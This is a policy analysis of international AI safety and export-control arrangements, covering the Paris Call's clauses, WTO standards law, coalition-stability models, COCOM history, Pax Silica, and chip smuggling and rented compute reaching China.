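Governments have also asked developers directly for commitments. In October 2023 the G7 published a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI, the result of talks known as the Hiroshima AI Process. Its 11 actions include testing models before and after release, reporting their limitations, and helping to develop international technical standards. The code describes management practices but sets no level of risk at which a developer must stop.

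The OECD opened a reporting scheme for the code in February 2025. Participating organisations answer a common questionnaire about how they identify risks, test models and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers without auditing them. Twenty organisations submitted reports in the first round that spring. Readers can compare the procedures that organisations describe, but the reports do not prove that those procedures work.

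The Hiroshima AI Process has many more governments supporting it than developers reporting under it. Its Friends Group began in May 2024 with 49 countries and regions. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications listed India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Serbia among the members in October 2025 in *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners’ Community* (2025). Indonesia and Serbia later joined China's WAICO, so a loose code can attract countries that would not choose a single technological bloc. But governments can join the Friends Group without requiring their developers to follow the code or file reports.

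### The Paris Call, clause by clause

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, signed on 9 November 2026, combines commitments by states with commitments by companies. The list of signatories changed within a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six states and ten companies. The latest official list, in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), names nine of each:

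- **States:** Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.
- **Companies:** OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Synthesia, Domyn and Black Forest Labs.

Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain are new on the Dutch list, which omits the Japanese company Sakana AI without explanation. Canada's version also names four civil society groups as signatories. The wording differs slightly too, as the Dutch text and the French host's version, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), include "verification" among the areas that need quick results, but Canada's does not.

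The table follows the order of the Dutch text.

| Subject | Who | Promise | Qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common framework for evaluation and risk management | Policymakers, researchers, developers | To establish one, with shared technical standards and tools | Builds on existing frameworks; no deadline |
| Test results | All signatories | To publish findings in a standard format and create a public repository | Only "non-sensitive" findings |
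| Safety standards | All signatories | To ensure strict compliance, with independent evaluation | Only standards that national authorities set or recognise |
| Liability for large-scale damage | Policymakers | None; they "recognize the need" for clear law | No common rule |
| Disclosure | Developers | To disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks | No stated audience or timing |
| Outside testing | Developers | To support qualified independent evaluators | "Where appropriate", proportionate to risk and consistent with existing arrangements |
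| Shutdown | Developers | To put in place ways to stop a model, including in training and internal use | Only for operations within their control |
| Removal of safeguards | Developers | None; they acknowledge the risk | Should preserve the benefits of open-weight development |
| Internal governance | Developers | To work on clear responsibilities, resources and independent oversight | No required structure |
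| Incident alerts | All signatories | To share information and provide early warning | Will explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" |
| Whistleblowers | Policymakers | To offer confidential channels without fear of retaliation | For concerns about systemic risks, on reasonable grounds |

The shutdown clause is the developers' firmest promise, and it covers even models that a company uses only internally. The clause has technical as well as legal limits, because a developer cannot shut down open-weight models that others have downloaded. Several signatories, including Mistral AI and Hugging Face, publish or distribute such models. Anyone with the weights can also try "abliteration", a way of editing a model so that it stops refusing harmful requests. The developers acknowledge this danger but don't say what they will do about it.

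The promise on outside testing is much weaker, because a developer can decide that a test is inappropriate or conflicts with an existing arrangement. Nothing in the Paris Call would clearly prevent OpenAI or Anthropic from accepting another request like the one the White House made in September 2026 to delay British testing.

"Strict compliance" is also weaker than it sounds, because the obligation depends on what each country has adopted. The clause mostly repeats the duty to obey the law in countries with detailed AI rules, and it requires nothing in countries that have not set or recognised a standard. It could still matter if the signatories agree on a common framework and their national authorities then recognise it.

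The promise to publish results in a standard format may prove the most useful. It addresses a problem that the joint tests exposed, and under the declaration the testing network is expected to help make methods and results comparable. But only four of the network's ten members signed: Britain, Canada, France and Japan. The other six are not committed under the Paris Call to using the same format.

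### Does the Paris Call lack teeth?

The French safety group CeSIA says the declaration lacks teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The text is good evidence for this, since it contains no penalties and no shared limit on risk. Scott (2026), in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, says it is unclear how anyone will enforce the commitments and doubts how effective they can be without the United States and China, or Google and Meta. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, but his government did not sign.

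Macron defends the declaration by saying that AI poses "real risks to our collective security" and that everyone involved made commitments on three priorities: independent evaluation, alerts about serious incidents, and developer responsibility. Supporters can also argue that a text with penalties would have taken far longer and probably attracted fewer companies. The declaration gives journalists, investors and employees specific promises to hold developers to, and a state can later turn some of them into law.

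That reply is reasonable for testing methods and whistleblower channels, which governments can start on now. It works less well for acceptable risk, because the hard part is agreeing on a limit, which the signatories did not try to do. The declaration would be more convincing if the signatories named an office to run the repository and published the first set of comparable results, so that outsiders could see which developers had taken part.

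### When is a standard "international" in trade law?

A standard has extra legal weight if it counts as international under the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a binding treaty. A member that writes a compulsory rule for a product must base it on a relevant international standard, unless the standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for the member's aim. A rule that follows such a standard and serves a legitimate aim, such as safety or national security, is also presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade, though another member can try to prove otherwise.

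These provisions decided a case in 2002, when Peru won its challenge to an EU rule that reserved the name "sardines" for a single species. An international food standard also allowed the name for other species, with a qualifying word such as the country of origin.

The agreement defines an international body as one whose membership is open to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members. In 2012 the WTO's Appellate Body applied this definition to a label for tuna caught without harming dolphins. Mexico argued that the United States should have used a standard developed under a regional agreement on dolphins. The Appellate Body disagreed, because a country could join that agreement only if the existing parties decided by consensus to invite it.

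The AI testing network would probably fail the same test. It has had ten members since 2024 and does not appear to offer other countries a right to join. Under principles that a WTO committee adopted in 2000, participation should be open at every stage of a standard's development, so letting outsiders read and copy the guide would not be enough. The Paris Call has a similar problem. It accepts new endorsements, but a country that endorses it now had no part in writing it. In any case, the declaration is too general to be a technical standard.

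ISO and IEC have the strongest claim to international status because national bodies from any country can apply to join. CEN and CENELEC are regional, so their standards do not qualify as international unless an international body also adopts them. WAICO, which China says any willing government may join, also plans to harmonise technical standards, and its status could be harder to settle. If it develops standards through an open process and governments widely recognise its work, it might pass the membership test more easily than a Western network with better laboratories. Others could then argue that a country outside WAICO should base its product rules on a WAICO standard, though that country could answer that the standard did not suit its aims.

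If a small group's standard fails the test, its members can still use it in their laws as long as the resulting rules do not discriminate and restrict trade no more than necessary. But they lose the presumption in their favour, and if a relevant ISO standard already exists, they may have to explain why they did not use it. An acceptable-risk limit would be easier to defend than a different way of measuring the same risk, because WTO law generally lets governments choose their own level of protection.

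The agreement on technical barriers covers goods, such as a medical device or a robot with AI inside. Hosted access to a model is probably a service, which falls under a separate WTO agreement. That agreement has weaker rules on standards, but it also recognises only organisations open to all WTO members. Enforcement has weakened since Peru and Mexico brought their cases. The Appellate Body stopped hearing appeals in December 2019, so a losing government can now block a ruling by appealing to it.

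A coalition that wants its testing methods to have influence abroad is therefore safer submitting them to SC 42. It could keep its own version that it can update quickly and ask its members' national standards bodies to propose the stable parts as formal standards. Opening the network itself to every country would also help, but the institutes would then have to separate standards work from any exchange of confidential test results.

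## What makes a coalition last?

When a government joins an export-control coalition, its own companies lose sales, but everyone who feels safer as a result shares the benefit. Economists study such arrangements as self-enforcing agreements, which members keep because doing so serves their interests, without a court or police force to compel them.

### Cartels that hold together

The usual test of stability comes from research on cartels. *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983) models an industry of identical firms. Some of them form a cartel and choose the price that maximises their joint profit, which means holding back output. The other firms sell as much as they like at that price, so they always earn more than the members.

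A firm in the cartel therefore seems to have every reason to leave. But if it leaves and raises its output, the price falls, and the firm has to weigh the extra sales against the lower price. Let D(k) be a member's profit when the cartel has k members, and F(k) the profit of a firm outside it. The cartel is internally stable if no member gains by leaving:

F(k − 1) ≤ D(k)

It is externally stable if no outsider gains by joining:

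D(k + 1) ≤ F(k)

A stable cartel meets both conditions. d'Aspremont and colleagues proved that at least one always exists when the number of firms is finite. The proof starts with a cartel of one and adds firms as long as an outsider would gain by joining. The process must stop, at the latest when no firms remain outside.

But a stable cartel can be very small. In the paper's numerical example, the only stable cartel has three firms, whether the industry has four firms or four thousand. With infinitely many tiny firms, no cartel is stable, because no single departure affects the price. Members stay only if leaving would noticeably damage something they value.

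### Treaties that nobody can enforce

Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, studied treaties, which no third party can enforce. The FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, published a worked version of the economist's model with ten identical countries that share a pollution problem. Each country's net benefit is:

NB = wQ − cq²/2

Here Q is the total reduction in pollution, q is the country's own reduction, w is the value of each unit of reduction to each country, and c determines how quickly a country's costs rise. Signatories choose the reductions that are best for them as a group, while each outsider chooses what is best for itself.

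With w = 10 and c = 0.25, each country gets 3,800 without a treaty. The stable treaty has three signatories, which get 4,600 each, while the seven outsiders get 6,200 each. A fourth signatory would get only 5,600, so no other country joins. The treaty raises the total benefit from 38,000 to 57,200, while full cooperation would raise it to 200,000. The three signatories achieve only about 12% of the possible gain.

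The result depends on the assumed shape of the costs and benefits. Under other assumptions in the same family of models, the number of signatories ranges from none to all. In one version, a treaty attracts many countries only when cooperation would achieve little more than what they would do anyway.

Barrett points out in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that governments may comply so well with treaties because they sign only those that require little of them. This makes it hard to judge a treaty by its compliance record. Penalties for breaking the rules achieve little if a member can avoid them by withdrawing. But if a group can make withdrawal unattractive, it can deter smaller breaches too, because smaller punishments are enough to deter those.

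### An illustration with twenty states

This example illustrates the theory with invented numbers. Suppose that twenty identical states could each adopt an export control. A state that adopts it loses 3.5, and all twenty states, including the adopter, gain 1. No state would adopt it alone, since it would lose 3.5 and gain only 1. If k states form a coalition and comply, each member nets k − 3.5 and each outsider gains k.

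| Members | Each member nets | A member that leaves gets | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.5 | 0 | Compliance is not worthwhile |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0 | Stable |
| 5 | 1.5 | 4 | A member leaves |
| 20 | 16.5 | 19 | A member leaves |

A coalition of four survives because every member is necessary. If one leaves, the other three would lose by complying, so they stop and the leaver gets nothing. In a coalition of five, a member can leave and still get 4 from the controls of the remaining four. The stable coalition of four produces a total benefit of 66 for the twenty states, a fifth of the 330 they would share if all complied.

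Now suppose that members also receive a club benefit worth e to each of them, such as easier access to chips. A member of a larger coalition nets k − 3.5 + e if it stays and gets k − 1 if it leaves. It stays if:

e ≥ 2.5

This condition no longer depends on the coalition's size, so a benefit of 2.5 is enough to keep any number of states in the coalition, up to all twenty.

The benefit also has to be reliable. If it is worth 3 but has a 20% chance of being withdrawn, its expected value is only 2.4, and larger coalitions break up. A benefit of 3 can sustain them only if the chance of losing it is at most one in six. A cautious government would want a lower risk, because it bears the burden of complying whether or not it receives the benefit.

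The coalition's final size depends on who gets the benefit. If all members receive it whether or not the group applies the control, four states remain. If only states that comply receive it, two states are enough to make compliance worthwhile, so members keep leaving until two remain. A club benefit that is slightly too small can therefore leave a coalition smaller than it would be with no benefit.

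### Where AI breaks the assumptions

The illustration treats all states as identical, but states differ greatly in AI. Little would remain of a chip coalition if the United States left, while Costa Rica's departure would hardly affect the supply of chips. The FAO notes that differences between countries can make it easier to see who would join, since some have more to gain, but they also make the model much harder to solve and can produce several stable outcomes.

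In the illustration, each state's control also adds the same benefit no matter how many other states have adopted it. Controls on advanced chips work differently, because a single outside supplier can undo them. The last supplier to join therefore adds much more benefit than the others and can demand a lot in return.

Another assumption is that a member thinking of leaving expects everyone else to stay. A more farsighted government would consider who might follow. In the illustration, a member of a coalition of eight nets 4.5. It would get 7 if it left and the others stayed, but a coalition of seven is not stable, and further departures would reduce it to four. The first leaver would then get only 4, so it does better to stay. By the same reasoning, coalitions of 12, 16 and even 20 can hold without any club benefit. This requires every government to expect the others to reason the same way,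 which is a demanding assumption when ministries change hands every few years. Still, the gloomy result depends partly on assuming that governments are short-sighted.

States in the model have no rival coalition to join. If a state had to leave its coalition to get a benefit worth r from a rival, its coalition would have to offer at least 2.5 + r to keep it. If the state could belong to both, it would get r either way, and the threshold would remain 2.5. Forcing Pax Silica's partners to give up China's WAICO would therefore increase the benefit the American coalition must offer each partner by whatever a seat in WAICO is worth to that partner.

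The model also assumes that every state gains from the controls and that nobody cheats in secret. China doesn't gain from controls meant to deny it chips, so it isn't a free rider. Barrett considers sanctions acceptable only against free riders, not against countries that never wanted what the treaty provides. Secret breaches are also a practical problem, especially for hosted access.

Finally, the illustration leaves out the downsides of providing the club benefit. In practice, chips are scarce, and each additional state with access to a powerful model is another place where someone might steal it. A supplier may reasonably stop offering the benefit to new members well before all twenty have it.

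### COCOM and the price of loyalty

COCOM, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, is the longest test of these ideas. The United States and its European allies founded it in November 1949 to keep strategic goods from the Soviet bloc. It met in Paris, had no treaty and decided unanimously. By the end, its 17 members were every NATO state except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia.

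In the early years, the United States provided western Europe with weapons, troops, and about $13 billion in Marshall Plan aid between 1948 and 1952. This support had much larger purposes than export control, but governments that depended on it had good reason to cooperate.

Washington also threatened to cut off aid. The Battle Act of 1951 required the president to do so when a country knowingly allowed strategic exports to the Soviet bloc, although he could make exceptions for most goods other than arms and nuclear materials. Presidents used those exceptions instead of cutting off allies. Barrett explains that such threats are hard to believe because carrying out a punishment usually harms the country that imposes it. Ending aid to France or Britain would have weakened the alliance that COCOM was meant to protect.

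The Battle Act did not deter all the sales it covered, or presidents would not have needed the exceptions. The unused punishment may still have deterred some sales, since a threat that works does not have to be carried out. The aid probably did more than the threat to keep members compliant.

Trade with China divided the members. After China entered the Korean War, they agreed to ban the export of many more goods to China than to the Soviet Union, and in 1952 they set up a separate committee to administer the stricter rules. Once the fighting ended in 1953, Britain and Japan wanted the trade back. British officials argued that China could buy the same goods through the Soviet Union anyway. In May 1957 Britain announced that it would apply the same export controls to China as to the Soviet Union, and most other members did the same within months. The United States kept its own near-total embargo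 until the early 1970s.

The outcome fits the theory fairly well. The Marshall Plan had ended five years earlier, so cooperation brought fewer rewards, and leakage through the Soviet Union had reduced the value of the China rules. But Britain abandoned one rule and stayed in the coalition, which the model doesn't allow for. Counting members would have made the coalition look stable in 1957, even as one of its main policies collapsed.

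COCOM lasted another 37 years, partly because its members still saw the Soviet Union as a military threat. They kept arguing over the lists, and some of their companies broke the rules, as Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway did in the 1980s. In 1985 the members relaxed controls on China, an adversary that the United States had come to value as a counterweight to Moscow.

The collapse of the Soviet bloc removed the reason for COCOM's embargo. Western governments were lending money to Russia and wanted its economy to grow, and Russia resented rules left over from the Cold War. American officials wanted to aim the controls at countries such as Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea, but the allies did not all agree on those targets or accept that Washington should keep its veto over their exports. In November 1993 the members decided to close COCOM, and it ceased to exist on 31 March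 1994.

### What Pax Silica offers its members

Pax Silica has to attract members with much smaller rewards than the Marshall Plan offered. The State Department hopes to put $250 million into its fund, which is about 2% of the Marshall Plan's total even before adjusting for inflation. Pax Silica's partners are also much richer than western Europe was in 1949, so money alone is unlikely to keep them.

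The initiative's main attraction is the access to AI technology that the founding *Pax Silica Declaration* holds out to trusted partners. Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* (2026) reports that signatories will get "concierge" services to help them buy American AI products. These services may save a government time, but the government still has to pay for the products and may need an export licence.

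Partners may also want to sell their own products. The American AI Export Program helps consortia of companies sell complete packages of chips, models and software abroad. The Atlantic Council found that foreign companies appear ineligible to join those consortia. In February 2026 the White House announced a plan to include partner countries' leading companies, but the Commerce Department did not mention it in its guidance the following month. A coalition that helps members buy but does little to help them sell will appeal more to Qatar, which has capital, than to South Korea, which has chipmakers.

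The customs project in Panama is the most concrete benefit so far. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Pax Silica Artificial Intelligence Assistance Project* (2026), a call for funding applications, approved shipments will get a "Fast Lane" through customs in participating economies. The system will keep a cryptographically signed record of where goods have been, and AI models will compare documents with X-ray images to find cargo that doesn't match its description.

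The U.S. Department of State does not base eligibility for its logistics project on Pax Silica membership, so faster customs clearance would not be a true club benefit, which only members receive. The Department's list of 21 priority economies includes Vietnam and Indonesia, although both have joined WAICO, and leaves out four Pax Silica signatories: Argentina, Chile, Germany and the Netherlands. When an applicant asked about non-signatories such as Nigeria, the Department replied that activities were limited to the countries on its list (U.S. Department of State, 2026). Separating eligibility from membership makes sense for a logistics project, which needs the right ports, but it gives governments no extra reason to stay in Pax Silica.

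The benefit is also uncertain. The notice offers about $50 million, "pending availability of funds", shared among one to three American organisations, and the Department expects others to pay for the system after the pilot. Bureaucracy Times found that the public listing gave the programme's estimated funding as $0, although this may only be an administrative discrepancy. As of 17 November, it could not confirm that anybody had received an award or that the system was operating.

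Some members have faced the costs of joining before seeing the benefits. Helberg, who designed Pax Silica, presented an economic security zone in the Philippines as the first of a network of manufacturing hubs, according to IANS's *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026). Maxwell (2026) reported in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* that by November tens of thousands of Filipinos were protesting against the proposed hub, which would cover about 3,000 football fields. The economic model treats a state's cost of membership as fixed, but in a democracy that cost can rise sharply after a government has signed.

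### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026, ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity at a retreat for Pax Silica's founders. The signatories were Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. All seven original members signed, as did three that joined before the June summit.

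Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) quotes the text and the State Department's release. The declaration identifies two kinds of assets that the signatories want to protect:

- **Sensitive technologies:** goods, software, materials, know-how and manufacturing capacity that could give a hostile actor a military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage.
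- **Critical infrastructure:** the physical and digital systems that support AI supply chains and essential services, such as ports, energy networks and communications.

These definitions are much broader than the entries on an export-control list. They contain no technical thresholds, so an exporter cannot use them to tell whether a particular chip is covered. But they give officials from ten countries a common starting point for deciding what belongs on a more precise list.

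The signatories also proposed five working groups to cover pro-innovation policy, the adoption of AI in important industries, supply chain cooperation, secure hubs for investment and supply, and the security and resilience of AI. The text uses the Trump administration's term for AI, "Super Intelligence".

The State Department says the declaration gives the coalition "a common baseline and a path to act on it". So far, signing has required almost nothing of members. According to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026), the text does not automatically create tariffs, trade bans or treaty-like legal obligations, and any specific measures will need later decisions. The signatories call for stronger enforcement of national policies but, as in the founding declaration, set no common rule.

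In the illustration's terms, the cost of compliance is still well below 1, so each government would comply with the declaration even if nobody else did. Ten signatures are therefore weak evidence that the coalition could survive a rule that hurts its members' companies. A better test would be a working group proposal that, for example, all ten stop selling a profitable type of chipmaking equipment.

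Another doubt is that neither Taiwan nor any EU government, including the Netherlands, signed. Controls on the most advanced chips would need the cooperation of the Dutch and Taiwanese governments, whether or not they join the group. The United States may have wanted to start with a few familiar partners, which is sensible for drafting definitions.

Barrett describes a choice between agreements that are "narrow but deep" and those that are "broad but shallow". He favours the broad kind for problems like climate change, where the total cost of action falls as more countries take part. The narrow kind is better suited to export controls on a concentrated industry, because a few suppliers can make the controls work and the rest of the world would add little.

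*Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) recommends dividing a difficult problem into separate but linked agreements. Pax Silica's five working groups could develop in the same way, with different members and obligations. Chip suppliers could agree on controls in one group while a larger number of countries cooperated on ports in another, and a dispute over chips would not have to end the work on ports.

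### A shared threat

The economic model leaves out fear, which clearly helped COCOM. Fear of the Soviet Union explains why members joined in 1949 and why they closed the committee after the Soviet Union had gone. But fear doesn't explain their quarrel over trade with China, because they all faced the same Chinese government and disagreed about how dangerous it was and how much trade was worth giving up.

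Pax Silica's members share a less definite threat. When India signed in February 2026, Helberg said the partners were rejecting "weaponised dependency", according to Lokmat Times' *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency* (2026). He meant the danger that a supplier of something essential will use it for blackmail. Countries can agree on that danger without agreeing to treat China as an enemy, which makes the coalition easier to join but also gives them less reason to accept losses. The Atlantic Council notes that even the Trump administration and its supporters in the technology industry disagree on whether China is an adversary, a competitor or a business opportunity.

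China's response could strengthen or weaken the common fear. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, accuses the signatories of building "an exclusive small circle" and blockading the AI supply chain. If Beijing punished one signatory by withholding minerals, the others might draw closer together or decide that membership had become too dangerous.

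### Concentrated supply

A coalition of a few suppliers is more stable than one with many because each member knows that the arrangement would collapse without it, as in the illustration's coalition of four. If the Netherlands left a chip coalition, it could not expect the others to maintain useful controls, because it is home to ASML, whose position in lithography the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* calls a bottleneck.

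But such a member can also hold out for better terms, and concentration doesn't last forever. Refusing to sell something encourages buyers to make it themselves, and even friendly governments want alternatives. The European Commission presented its Pax Silica signature as part of building the EU's "tech sovereignty", shortly after adopting a package that included a second Chips Act. As more countries learn to make advanced chips, each supplier becomes less necessary, and the coalition starts to resemble the larger, unstable ones in the model.

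Mineral supply is already a weakness for Pax Silica. The Atlantic Council argues that Australia and India cannot supply all the minerals the coalition's members need. It recommends a fund to build refineries in mineral-producing countries, which would give them a reason to cooperate that lasts longer than a purchase contract.

### Officials' habits and domestic law

After COCOM closed, its former members kept applying its old control lists through their own laws while they negotiated a successor, which took until 1996. Licensing officers still had the same manuals and companies still had compliance departments, so the controls continued without anyone having to keep deciding to maintain them.

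The effects of habit and law are hard to separate because the same officials applied both, but law is probably the stronger influence. Officials who have spent years exchanging information with foreign colleagues may want to continue, but a new minister can tell them to stop. Repealing an export-control law takes longer and gives its defenders time to object. EU exporters would still need licences for items on the EU's list even if every member state left the Wassenaar Arrangement.

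Controls passed by a legislature are harder to remove than regulations, though also harder to update. The AI Diffusion Rule was easy to abandon because it was a regulation rather than an act of Congress. Pax Silica has neither legislation nor regulation behind it, because its declarations don't require members to change their laws. Its working groups could build some habit of cooperation by giving officials regular tasks with named counterparts, provided that the groups actually meet.

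### Can members rely on the United States?

The benefits of Pax Silica depend mostly on the US government, which can also withdraw them, as it showed in June 2026 when it cut off foreign access to Anthropic's newest models. The Pax Silica summit that month was meant to show partners the advantages of American technology.

India, which had signed four months earlier, was seeking an American assurance against "abrupt AI technology cutoffs" on the day of the summit, according to a headline that accompanied the *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* report. The State Department responded to such worries by saying that American technological dominance and the protection of critical technologies "are not mutually exclusive", The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) reported. That may be true for the United States, but it offers little comfort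 to a partner that loses access because of that protection.

COCOM survived similar behaviour. In 1982 the United States tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline, even under existing contracts. Britain, France, Italy and West Germany resisted, and Washington withdrew the measures within five months. No member left COCOM over the dispute. But its members relied on American troops for their defence, so they could tolerate a good deal of American unreliability in trade. Several Pax Silica partners have no comparable security guarantee, and some can turn to Chinese models that anyone may download.

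The Atlantic Council warns that members must see value in Pax Silica "beyond the next three years", roughly the time left in President Trump's term when it wrote. A later administration could drop the initiative as easily as Trump's dropped the AI Diffusion Rule. Governments that expect this will take what the coalition offers now and avoid commitments that would be hard to reverse.

The United States could make its promises more believable by giving up some control over them. Congress could put the fund and its eligibility rules into law. Contracts for chips or computing power could run for several years and guarantee notice or compensation if the government interrupts them. A smaller benefit that partners can count on may do more to keep them in the coalition than a larger one they might lose. In the illustration, a guaranteed benefit of 2.6 holds the coalition together, while a benefit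 of 3 with a one-in-five chance of being withdrawn does not.

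## How do controlled chips and models get out?

Members have less reason to stay in a coalition if the buyers it means to exclude get the technology anyway. Chips and AI models leak through several channels, and no single government is well placed to watch all of them.

| Channel | Government best placed to notice | Rule that applies |
|---|---|---|
| Resale of chips through third countries | The transit state, through its customs service | The supplier state's re-export licence; the transit state's own permits |
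| Rental of computing power abroad | The state that hosts the data centre | A US control on the chips' end use, since November 2026 |
| Theft of model weights | The developer's home state, if the developer detects the theft | Criminal law |
| Training on a stronger model's outputs | The developer's home state, if companies share their logs | The developer's terms of use; possibly intellectual-property law |
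| Independent development | States that supply chipmaking tools and memory | Export controls on those inputs only |

### Chips resold through third countries

Until November 2026, an American company could ship advanced AI chips to Singapore or Malaysia without a licence. The buyer needed a licence only to send them on to China, so the first legal check came after the chips had left the United States. Resale inside China is legal, so sellers there can look for customers fairly openly.

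Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most detailed estimate of chip smuggling into China. Its median estimate is that, by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought in chips with as much computing power as 660,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used data-centre chip. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be roughly a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's.

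Epoch AI estimated chip smuggling into China using evidence from both the export side and the Chinese side. On the export side, it added up allegations from indictments and news investigations, which total almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then subtracted some for false reports and chips that may never have arrived, and added many more for undetected cases, which gave a median of about 530,000. On the Chinese side, it multiplied the number of grey-market vendors by the volume each one probably handles, and got about 700,000.

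The weakest number in Epoch AI's estimate is the share of smuggling that comes to light. Its central guess is 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, but it considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. Epoch AI averaged random draws from its two models, which made the combined range narrower than the range from either model. This probably makes the result look more precise than the evidence allows, since some of the same chips may be counted in both models.

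Two cases account for about 90% of the alleged total. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, a US server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to a front company, although the prosecutors explicitly trace only $510 million worth to China in the indictment. The other case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company. According to press reports that Epoch AI used, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it is cooperating with American inspections (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). Epoch AI says it is possible that none of the missing chips reached China.

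Other estimates are similar. CNAS (2025), a Washington research organisation, estimated around 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. But ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI took part of its grey-market model from CNAS, so the agreement among the three is weaker evidence than it looks.

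Trade statistics offer a more independent check. Juniewicz points out in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The $3.2 billion gap is hard to explain by the innocent discrepancies that are common in trade data, such as differences in how countries treat goods in transit, although not every server contains restricted chips.

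C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit networks, used public documents to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million. C4ADS also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips in six months as part of larger contracts. It counted only chips named in the documents and says the true volume is almost certainly higher.

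Customs officers in a transit country can inspect shipments that officials in Washington cannot. In 2025, under American pressure, Malaysia began requiring permits to ship US-origin AI chips. The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026) reports that its customs service seized 72 servers there in June 2026. The shipping documents described them as "computer components" bound for another destination in Asia. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports a similar case in October. That seizure equals about 0.4% of the gap in the trade figures, so border inspections evidently catch little of whatever is passing through.

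The export-control regimes' denial notices would not have helped much here, because the chips needed no licence to reach Singapore or Malaysia and so there was no refusal to report. Investigators have to share information about completed sales instead, and they have done so unevenly. At the FBI's request, Indonesian officials raided the office of Megaspeed's local subsidiary and found server racks without chips. But Singapore's home affairs ministry says the American authorities did little to help its own investigations despite repeated requests, especially over Supermicro (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*).

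### Renting the chips instead

A Chinese company can train a model on chips it does not own by renting computing power in a third country, so that only data and the finished model cross the border. In March 2025, Chinese engineers reportedly flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data, planning to build models on Nvidia chips there and take the models home. Malaysia's government was checking those reports that June, according to Fortune (2025).

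Renting controlled chips was generally lawful because, as Mondaq explains, the US had held for nearly twenty years that providing cloud computing power is not an export. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* called remote access "a path of least resistance" for companies that could not buy the chips. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate leaves out rented chips, so it understates how much American computing power Chinese developers could use.

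The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to give the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) clear authority over rented computing power. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, published by the AI policy research institute IAPS, supports the bill but argues that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly. In November 2026, BIS instead issued a rule under an existing export-control law. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it.

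### The American rule of November 2026

The interim final rule took effect on 19 November 2026, before the public had commented on it. It deals with rental by requiring a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if the supplier knows they will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. The requirement applies to suppliers anywhere in the world.

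According to Morrison Foerster, "significant" in the control means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's peak speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 such chips. Training a leading model takes thousands, so the control should cover that work but not smaller rentals. Several sites count as one if the operator links them to work as a unit. A licence can also become necessary after the original sale if a data centre starts to serve Chinese customers above the threshold.

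Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media. Morrison Foerster warns that the text contains "contestable" claims about whether earlier rentals were legal, so operators that thought they were following the law may still face questions.

The control depends on data-centre operators knowing who their customers are. Operators will have to trace direct and indirect ownership to find out whether a local company has a Chinese parent. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the rule as requiring "robust due diligence". A host government can check company registers and question directors, which the United States cannot do abroad without help.

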